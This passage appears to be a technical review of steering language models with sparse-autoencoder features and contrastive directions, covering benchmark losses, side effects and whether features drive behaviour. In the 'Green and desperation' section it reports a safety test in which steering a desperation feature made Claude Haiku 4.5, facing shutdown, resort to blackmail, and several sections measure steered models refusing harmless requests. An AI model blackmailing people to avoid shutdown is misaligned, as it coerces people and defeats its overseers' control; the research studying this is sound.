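Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet was an early attempt to measure such losses. Anthropic steered 29 features, all related to social bias or political ideology, and tested the model's ability on MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical research. Scores held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range, sometimes until the model was unusable. Anthropic may have missed small losses inside the range because it estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question.

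O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found larger losses in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. To make the model refuse harmful requests more often, they collected the SAE features active while it refused one such request, clamped candidates to a high value, and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently. The table compares two clamp values with the unsteered model and a system prompt about safety. All figures are percentages, and the refusal rates come from the Wild Guard set of requests.

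| | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The steered model unsurprisingly refused more harmless requests. Its losses on the other three tests are harder to explain, because it never refused a benchmark question. Its MMLU scores fell in every category, including mathematics, and it chose answer C far more often than any other letter, so some of the MMLU loss may reflect a preference for that letter rather than missing knowledge. Such a preference can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

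To see whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. This could damage benchmark scores even more than steering refusal did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The philosophy result points to a problem with strong feature steering in general, although the paper's abstract suggests that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability. A random-direction control would help show whether the size of the edit alone causes the damage. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered the MMLU score, from 68% to 59%.

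### Steering compared with prompting

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written description of a behaviour into SAE feature edits. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A language model graded how well each answer showed the style (0 to 5) and how coherent it was (1 to 5).

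| | 8B: style | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: style | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The effect on accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the style. Exam questions already elicit concise and diplomatic answers, and steering the 8B model towards either style left its accuracy at about 61%. Steering it to be humorous reduced accuracy to 32%, and steering it to be educational reduced it to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Some of the drop came from answers that lacked the required answer tag, which counted as wrong.

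Sprejer and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to the steering mechanism rather than the styles, because prompting for the same styles did not reduce accuracy. But the prompts also changed the style less, by 0.20 points on the 8B model compared with 0.56 for Auto Steer. The combined method is better evidence for their view, because on the 8B model it changed the style by 1.08 points, more than any other method, yet reduced accuracy less than Auto Steer alone.

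A fairer comparison varies the strength of each method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using up to 500 target concepts from a list of SAE features. Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Whenever an activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model did, it also caused more side effects overall. This result depends on how one combines losses in fluency, ability and safety into a single score. Methods that trained their intervention tended to have a better trade-off than methods that did not, such as steering with plain SAE decoder directions. When prompts were in languages other than English, the target effect often survived, but answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

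### Why some studies find almost no loss

Other experiments with SAE features found much smaller performance losses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), MMLU scores for four models stayed within 3.5 points of their unsteered values throughout the main range of steering strengths. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes the performance loss from steering personality traits as nearly negligible.

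Steering strength probably explains much of the disagreement, since O'Brien and colleagues' model lost about 10 points on MMLU at a clamp value of 10 and 33 points at 12. The choice of feature matters too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered three features of Gemma-3-12B at the same strength and tested the model on GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice science questions. The score fell from 37.9% to 33.3% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 13.6% with the third. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so with the last two features the model probably often gave no usable answer.

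The position of the edit can matter as much. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, MMLU scores collapsed when rival methods, at their best settings, edited every token, and the model wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers. The main comparison avoided this by steering only the last token of the prompt. A report of "no capability loss" therefore applies only to the feature, strength and tokens tested.

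### Translations that run on

A steered model can score lower on a benchmark without having become worse at the task. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language. They steered the models by adding the decoder direction of a feature for German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. As a baseline, they named the language in the prompt. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a reference translation. The table averages their results over the five languages.

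| Model | Prompt: right language | Prompt: BLEU | Steering: right language | Steering: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 30.9 | 96% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 34.8 | 91% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 30.7 | 91% | 14.8 |

Steering nearly always produced the right language, but BLEU fell by half or more. Zwirner and colleagues attribute this to models that translated the sentence and then kept generating text, sometimes in loops such as "2.2.2.2". They scored the first 128 tokens of each output, so the extra text lowers the score. A perfect translation of 40 tokens, followed by 88 tokens that match nothing in the reference, would score about 30 out of 100.

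The paper's examples suggest that the translations also got worse. The steered German begins "Auf Montag" where it should be "Am Montag" and gives the word for "chip" the wrong gender, and the Chinese sentence about a plane crash is garbled. The paper also chose the best feature for each language by its results on this task, which makes steering look more effective than it is.

A second task showed much less damage. Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. The last column counts only answers in the right language.

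| Target | Method | In the right language | Correct, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompt | 36% | 75% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 71% |
| German | Both | 84% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 62% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 55% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 65% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 58% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 57% |

Steering alone was 4 to 7 points less accurate than prompting in the last column. This is weak evidence that steering reduces accuracy, because there were only 100 questions per language and the prompted figure for Chinese is based on 20 answers. When all 100 questions are counted, the combined method gave by far the most correct answers in the right language.

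Strengthening SAE language features can also raise scores. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) reports that strengthening a few of them raised Gemma-3-12B's scores on multilingual tests, while rescaling the whole activation left scores close to the baseline. The gains varied by task, and the paper does not claim that every ability improved.

### Changes in related behaviours

Anthropic's bias study looked for side effects closer to the steering target. It used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, as well as BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine social categories. The table shows how the results changed as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

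| Feature steered | Intended or expected change | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers down 47% | Anti-immigration answers down from 25% to near zero |

Steering with the gender bias "awareness" feature increased age bias, and it affected age bias more than gender bias. A feature can be active on discussions of bias without making the model less biased. The pro-life feature changed immigration answers more than the immigration feature did (3.9%), although the pro-life feature does not appear to be active on text about immigration.

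Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in human writing, so the change may be what one would expect from a model that has learned this association. It is a side effect only if the experimenter wanted to adjust one opinion rather than a whole political outlook. Steering a feature for political neutrality raises a similar question. It increased anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split between the two options, which is arguably what neutrality requires.

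Steering a feature for considering multiple perspectives had a welcome side effect, lowering bias scores in all nine BBQ categories without reducing accuracy. Anthropic also found in a limited experiment that prompting had about as many effects on neighbouring topics as feature steering. Some of these effects may therefore come from how the model connects topics, regardless of the method used to influence it.

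Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, measured such spillover across 17 datasets. They call it entanglement and define it as

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average runs over all datasets outside the target category. Their directions came from contrasting prompts instead of a dictionary. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgement. Scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2%. That is far less than in the studies of strong SAE steering above, partly perhaps because Siu and colleagues rejected directions that disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

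Squaring the differences removes their sign, which can hide side effects that go in opposite directions in different models. When Siu and colleagues steered models to contradict their source text less often, Gemma-2-2B became more left-leaning in its political answers and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning. Steering with a harmless aim can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, a risk that Goyal and Daumé say standard checks can miss.

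### Effects among 67 behaviours

Most studies choose a few side effects to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim, Zhang and Sun instead measured how steering each of many behaviours affects all the others. Their list has 67 behaviours, including using analogies, asking for clarification, debugging persistently and showing empathy. They made a steering direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed their target behaviour.

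The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact, generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within it, and had a larger language model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt. If M_ij is the average slope for behaviour j when they steered behaviour i, and w_i is the width of the range, the total change is

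Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

This took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

After correction for the number of tests, 33% to 50% of pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Effects smaller than about 0.1 would usually have escaped detection, so the percentages describe what an experiment of this size can find, and a larger one would probably find more. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. These are some of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B:

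| Behaviour steered | Behaviour measured | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

The examples have something in common. Steering towards fuller answers brings more suggestions, examples and explanation, and steering towards brief answers removes them. Ong and colleagues found that this single pattern, elaboration versus terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's table of effects. In symbols, the pattern is

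Δ_ij ≈ s_i t_j

where s_i is how far steering behaviour i pushes the model towards elaboration, and t_j is how much the score for behaviour j rises when the model elaborates.

Ong and colleagues tested whether the scoring model simply gives longer answers higher marks on everything. In unsteered answers, the strongest shared pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the scores are not all measuring the same thing. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the main pattern remained after they removed the usual relationship between length and each score.

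The pattern also leaves a lot unexplained. For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, depending on the model, most of the effect lay outside the pattern. When Ong and colleagues subtracted the pattern, at least 80% of effects kept their sign. The behaviours with the most side effects also differed between models.

The scores are a weak point. A second language model's scores largely matched the first's, but when one author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the preset standard on only four.

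### Why similarity cannot predict one-way effects

Researchers often use the cosine similarity between two steering directions to guess whether one will affect the other. Ong and colleagues tested this on held-out behaviours. In the three models, ordinary cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the effects. The best of five variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so choosing it required the measurements it was supposed to predict. Similarity to the model's refusal direction, a common safety check, did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals in any model.

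Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign (187 pairs in total). Nearly all of the pairs that Ong and colleagues could retest passed a stricter check.

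When steering feature A changes B by a different amount than steering B changes A, no symmetric measure can predict both effects, because f(v_i, v_j) always equals f(v_j, v_i). Suppose steering A changes B by +0.3 and steering B changes A by −0.2. Any single prediction has the wrong sign for at least one of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.05, which misses each by 0.25. Whitening the space or removing a shared component before taking the cosine does not help, because the result is still symmetric.

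The elaboration pattern shows how the effects of two behaviours on each other can have opposite signs. Suppose elaborating increases both thoroughness and disclosure of uncertainty (t = 0.5 for each). Steering towards thoroughness makes the model elaborate more (s = 0.6), but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it elaborate less (s = −0.4), perhaps because it says that it is unsure and stops. Steering towards thoroughness then changes disclosure by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and steering towards disclosure changes thoroughness by −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. These values are invented, and Ong and colleagues did not show that this mechanism explains their example.

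Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity performs poorly. At least about three quarters of the pairs with effects in both directions had matching signs, which a good symmetric measure could have predicted. Cosine similarity also ignores how later layers process the edit.

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From unsteered answers, they learned a matrix W that estimates activations four to five layers after the edit from those at the edited layer. They also trained a probe r_j to recognise each behaviour in the later activations. The forecast for the effect of i on j is

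⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

which can have a different value, or a different sign, when i and j change places.

Among the tenth of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine similarity, scored on its own top tenth, was right in 66% to 75% of cases, and a matched comparison could not distinguish the forecast's advantage from zero. Cosine similarity could do this well because it is bound to fail only on opposite-signed pairs, which are a minority.

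The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity was clearer when ranking the side effects of a new steering direction from most positive to most negative. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise limited the best possible correlation to about 0.83 to 0.91. The average effect on each behaviour, regardless of steering direction, was a better predictor of how large an effect would be, because some behaviours change easily whichever direction is steered.

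### What carries over to dictionary features

All of Ong and colleagues' directions came from contrasting prompts, so the figures of 33% to 50% do not apply to SAE features or J-lens vectors. A direction made this way captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If prompts for initiative also call for fuller answers, the direction for initiative will contain some elaboration, and so will many other directions. An SAE might represent elaboration as a separate feature, and steering on a narrower feature could then cause fewer side effects. But a single feature may need a larger coefficient to have a useful effect, and the larger coefficient also causes side effects.

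The symmetry argument also applies to dictionaries, since it holds for any set of directions. It may matter even more for them, because the cosine similarity between two decoder directions leaves out both encoder directions.

Some evidence also suggests that different steering vectors built from a dictionary can have broadly similar effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. Each vector was a mixture of SAE features, with 48 to 113 of 16,384 features accounting for half of its squared length. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering on one trait also moved others, mostly along a single axis of how independently the model acts. This resembles the elaboration pattern, but the evidence comes from one model and from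 vectors that combine many features. Anthropic's political results are the closest match for single features, but they cover only a few topics.

### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

Steering can improve a target score without producing the intended change. In the Phi-3 experiment, it made the model more likely to refuse requests in general, rather than better at judging harm. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 58% to 96%, but refusals of harmless requests rose even more, from 6% to 68%, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from 52 to 28 points.

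Signal detection theory can measure how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, separately from its general tendency to refuse. Its usual measure, d′, converts the refusal rate for each kind of request to a position on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. From the figures that O'Brien and colleagues report, d′ was about 1.8 for the unsteered model, 1.6 at a clamp value of 10 and 1.3 at 12, so the steered model was worse at telling the two kinds apart. d′ was also lower with the system prompt, at 1.4.

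Raedler, Li and colleagues describe a similar case in social bias in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*. Steering pretrained models away from stereotypes reduced stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, the same kind of steering mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The overall scores did not show this difference.

For example, suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are stereotyped, 30 are relevant and free of stereotypes, and 20 are irrelevant. After steering, 50 are still stereotyped, but 45 are relevant and free of stereotypes and only 5 are irrelevant. A score that counts only the relevant, stereotype-free answers rises by half, even though the model is as likely to give a stereotyped answer as before. Reporting all three groups separately would reveal this.

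Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so that one edit affects unrelated behaviours at once. Whether or not this explanation is right, the result matters for steering research because most of the models people use are fine-tuned. A method that works as intended on a pretrained model may need to be checked again on the fine-tuned version, even if its main score improves by the same amount.

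## Steering on a feature and steering on a correlate

A feature named after the texts that activate it may not have a matching effect on the output. It can be active whenever a text concerns some concept without contributing to the behaviour the experimenter wants to change, in which case steering along it is steering on a correlate.

A direction detects a concept if the activation's projection onto it separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. It drives a behaviour if moving the activation along it makes the behaviour more or less likely. Some directions do both, but the model may still not rely on them in ordinary use. It relies on a direction for a behaviour only if the variation that ordinary text produces along that direction influences the behaviour.

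### Green and desperation

In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic described in *Circuits Updates* two features that look alike by the usual criteria but have different effects. They asked a model for the colour of grass and examined features from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. The two features were in similar middle layers and were active on the same token of the prompt. Both were most active on code that mentions green, and their decoder directions favoured output tokens that were all related to green. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

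Goel and colleagues explain the difference by what each feature connects to. They measure how directly one feature influences a later one using a virtual weight, which is the inner product of the first feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. They weight each connection by how the two features are active together on ordinary text, because a connection has no effect if its features are never active together. By this measure, the first green feature mainly feeds features for hex codes, the six-digit notation for colours on web pages. The second feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that directly promotes the word "green".

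This suggested that the first feature should matter when the prompt asks for a colour's hex code. The model answered 00FF00 when asked for the hex value of green. With negative steering on the first feature, it answered 0000FF, the code for blue. The first feature therefore drives the model's answer when it writes the colour's code, though it is only a correlate when the model names the colour. Whether a feature is a correlate depends on the behaviour being tested.

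In a second case, a safety test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that discovers it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel and colleagues tried positive steering on several features related to desperation, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. It was also the only one whose downstream connections suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing desperation.

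To test whether downstream connections help more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, exactly one feature changed the answer to a given prompt under negative steering. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

normalised rank = (position of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

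so 0 means first place and 1 means last.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the usual descriptions were barely better than chance. In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4 and 0.355 to about 2.1. The test is also so small that moving the right feature from last place to first in a single group would change the average by 0.1, about as much as the whole improvement. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

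### From activity to effect

The inference "this feature is active on X, so it drives X-behaviour" needs four premises:

1. X is the right description of what activates the feature.
2. The direction that the feature writes carries the same concept as the direction that detects it.
3. Later layers read what the feature writes, on the kind of prompt in question.
4. What they do with it is the behaviour of interest and not some other behaviour that involves the same concept.

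The first premise can fail because a few examples can fit several descriptions. In another of Goel and colleagues' groups, three features looked related to blue. One was a general colour feature, and another was active on red, green and blue as a set, as in RGB notation. Only the third changed the answer when the model had to name the colour of a sapphire.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the prompt. For example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed answers about a passage's language but not how the model continued the passage. The fourth premise fails for the desperation features that led the model to talk about desperation. A good label would not have prevented that mistake, because "desperation" accurately described all the desperation features.

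### Input scores and output scores

The second premise is the easiest to check on a large scale. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) defined two scores for an SAE feature. Both start from a list L of the 20 tokens with the highest logits when the unembedding matrix is applied directly to the feature's decoder direction.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are in L:

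S_in = (activating tokens in L) / (all activating tokens examined)

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering on the feature. If p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

The rank hardly affects the score in practice. With a vocabulary of 256,000, a token at rank 1,000 still has a factor of 0.996, so the score nearly equals the change in probability.

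One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering on it didn't make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering on it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

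Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, input scores were often high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those few were not especially good for steering. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

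The input and output scores measure slightly less than their names suggest. A feature that is active on the word before "hair" has an input score of zero even if it detects its context perfectly, because the activating word is not in L. A middle-layer feature that changes an answer through several later steps can have an output score near zero if the words in L never appear. For example, the "spider" vector changed an answer from 8 to 6, and a score based only on the word "spider" would not have captured that effect.

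Features with higher output scores steered better. In text of up to 20 tokens, the average number of words from L was about 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with a score of at least 0.9. Removing features at random didn't help. But this test nearly repeats the selection, since both involve counting the same words after the same kind of edit, so an independent benchmark is more informative.

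### The AxBench dispute

AxBench, the benchmark on which clamping did worse than addition, provided the best-known evidence against steering with SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE features did worse than a simple difference of means, and far worse than a prompt. The score combines ratings for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and runs from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the test and then kept only features with a high output score:

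| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training small additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain over the original SAE result as nearly threefold. Some of that gain did not come from feature selection, because their own run without selection already scored much higher than AxBench had reported. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable language-model judge may explain the discrepancy. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain was present before they removed any features. At layer 20, selection accounts for most of the gain.

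The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because the SAE average covers only the features that passed the filter, while the other averages cover all the benchmark's concepts. So the experiment shows that one can recognise in advance which features will steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for whatever concept a user asks for.

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, changes the labels as well as the selection. It uses posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums have tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of feature and tag, it predicts that a post has the tag if the feature is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and scores these predictions against the real tags. It then drops rare tags and features with low output scores, keeps the 50 best pairs, and uses each tag as the label for its paired feature.

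On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. But the features were different from those in AxBench, the steering strength was tuned for each feature instead of being the same for all, and the labels were simpler than AxBench's automatic descriptions. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels. With their old automatic labels, the selected features still steered better than random ones, so better selection explains part of the improvement.

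Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, which is surprising because features were then selected only by what they detect. If detecting a concept were unrelated to driving the output toward it, this should not have worked. A likely reason is that the concepts were topics. A text about baseball will probably stay about baseball, so a feature that tracks the topic also helps predict the next words, and training tends to make later layers use it. The same argument doesn't apply to a feature for questions that the model ought to refuse. The matching was also stricter than usual, because a feature had to be active on most posts with the tag and few without it, rather than merely have some relevant top examples.

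The dispute has therefore narrowed. SAE features carefully selected for steering can work about as well as some trained methods, but prompting still does better on this benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* itself calls feature steering a form of controlled damage that is more useful for research than in a product.

### Correlating first and intervening second

Another way to choose features is to look for those that are active when the model succeeds, then check by steering whether they cause the success. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, automated this. For each SAE feature i they computed the correlation, over many questions, between its activation z_i while the model was answering and the score y of the answer:

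r_i = Cov(z_i, y) / √(Var(z_i) Var(y))

They took the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer and steered along its decoder direction, using its average activation on successful answers as the coefficient. A stricter version kept only the features that improved results on separate validation questions.

The number of features that passed this check roughly indicates how often a feature that correlates with a behavior also causes it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cho and colleagues kept features from 27 of 31 layers for refusing harmful requests, 24 of 31 for MMLU and only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that test. Subtracting features that were active on wrong answers did not correct the answers. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting one such feature had no effect, and subtracting one per layer reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 14% to under 1%.

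Passing the check does not show why a feature helps. On MMLU-Pro, steering raised Gemma's accuracy from 14.0% to 17.6% when the model could write anything, but only from 30.3% to 31.0% when it had to choose one of the answer letters. Most of the gain apparently came from answering in the expected form. The evidence on MMLU is mixed. Forcing the unsteered model to give a letter raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4% in one run, and steering without that restriction reached 56.3%. But when Cho and colleagues removed all features related to formatting, the remaining 14 kept 89% of the gain. Steering the model while forcing it to give a letter would be a cleaner test.

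The controls used by Cho and colleagues show that the selected features are less destructive than the control features, but not that they cause correct answers. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3% with randomly chosen features and to 6.2% with features chosen from shuffled scores. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so these results are well below chance, although Cho and colleagues call them close to it. The random features must have broken the model's ability to give a valid answer.

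For refusals, the features affected more than the intended distinction. In one run at the standard strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46% to 60%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 2% to 22%. The model's ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′ as in the Phi-3 experiment, fell from about 1.9 to 1.0.

A high correlation is also a poor guide to which features matter most. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* studies how to make a model answer from a supplied passage when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The usual method ranks features by how strongly they are statistically associated with this behaviour (their mutual information) and steers dozens of them together. At layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, the most effective single feature ranked fairly low, and some features worked better alone than the whole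 group did.

The proposed explanation is that a few strong features also activate many weak ones, which then correlate with the behaviour just as well. To find the strong ones, the experimenters steered each feature separately and recorded which five features in each affected layer rose most. A feature is a better candidate if many others activate it. Steering along a short path of such features (eight in Gemma 2 9B) outperformed the best many-feature method by an average of 18%. The pattern of connections was stable even with 10 examples. Goel and colleagues' method also uses a feature's connections, but it counts outgoing ones instead of incoming ones.

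### Perfect detection and failed control

A feature can detect a concept almost without error and still have no effect on the behaviour we would expect it to control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time, yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier on its activations perfectly separated the invented names from real ones.

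One SAE feature at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, so the label "unknown entity" would fit it. Multiplying its activation by up to 50 didn't change the number of refusals, and the model lost two correct answers about real things. The average difference between activations on invented and real names separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

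A choice of output format gave the opposite result. The model normally put JSON, a data format, inside a code block. Galeone and colleagues built a direction by taking the unembedding row for an opening brace and subtracting the row for the code-block marker. Readings along this direction separated the two formats, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 (of 26) removed the code block from every answer. None of 100 random directions did so. The direction therefore both detects the format and drives it, which is expected so close to the output because the direction is built from the rows that decide between the two tokens.

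Galeone and colleagues measured the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. They built the detection direction from the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus those for confident openings such as "The", and the refusal direction from the rows for words such as "cannot" minus those for words such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 both before and after instruction training, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They take this consistency as a sign of something basic about language models.

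A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. The detection direction gives each of its ten words a weight of 1/5 and the refusal direction gives each of its eight a weight of 1/4. If the rows of different words were orthogonal and equally long, the shared words alone would produce a cosine similarity of

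(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

This is almost exactly the figure for Gemma, and it would be the same in every model. We can therefore infer little from the cosine about how knowledge and refusal are related, but the steering results don't depend on it.

They also report that turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals of harder invented questions from 13% to 60%, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the turn helped, because in their earlier comparison on 20 invented names, the unturned direction led to 85% refusals and the turned one to 90%, a difference of one question.

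Galeone and colleagues conclude that no angle measured in advance can show whether a behaviour is steerable, because many directions can detect the same thing. Their two detectors for invented names were nearly orthogonal to each other, so there is no single angle between the direction that detects and the direction that drives.

### From effect to use

The other inference runs in the opposite direction: "adding this direction produces X, so the model uses it for X." Its premises are different:

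1. On ordinary text, the activation varies along the direction when X varies.
2. The edit is of a size that occurs on ordinary text.
3. It reaches the output by the same route as the ordinary variation.
4. Taking the ordinary variation away changes X.

The blackmail result satisfies none of these by itself. Haiku 4.5 normally refuses in that scenario, so there is no unsteered blackmail for the desperation feature to explain. The experiment shows that the feature can produce blackmail when steered, which may be reason enough to monitor it. It does not establish whether desperation would ever lead the model to blackmail anyone without steering.

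Galeone and colleagues' refusal direction does not fully meet the first premise. Adding it makes the model refuse, but readings along it separate invented names from real ones only moderately well, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Large coefficients make the second premise doubtful, and the dormant pathways described earlier are cases where the third fails.

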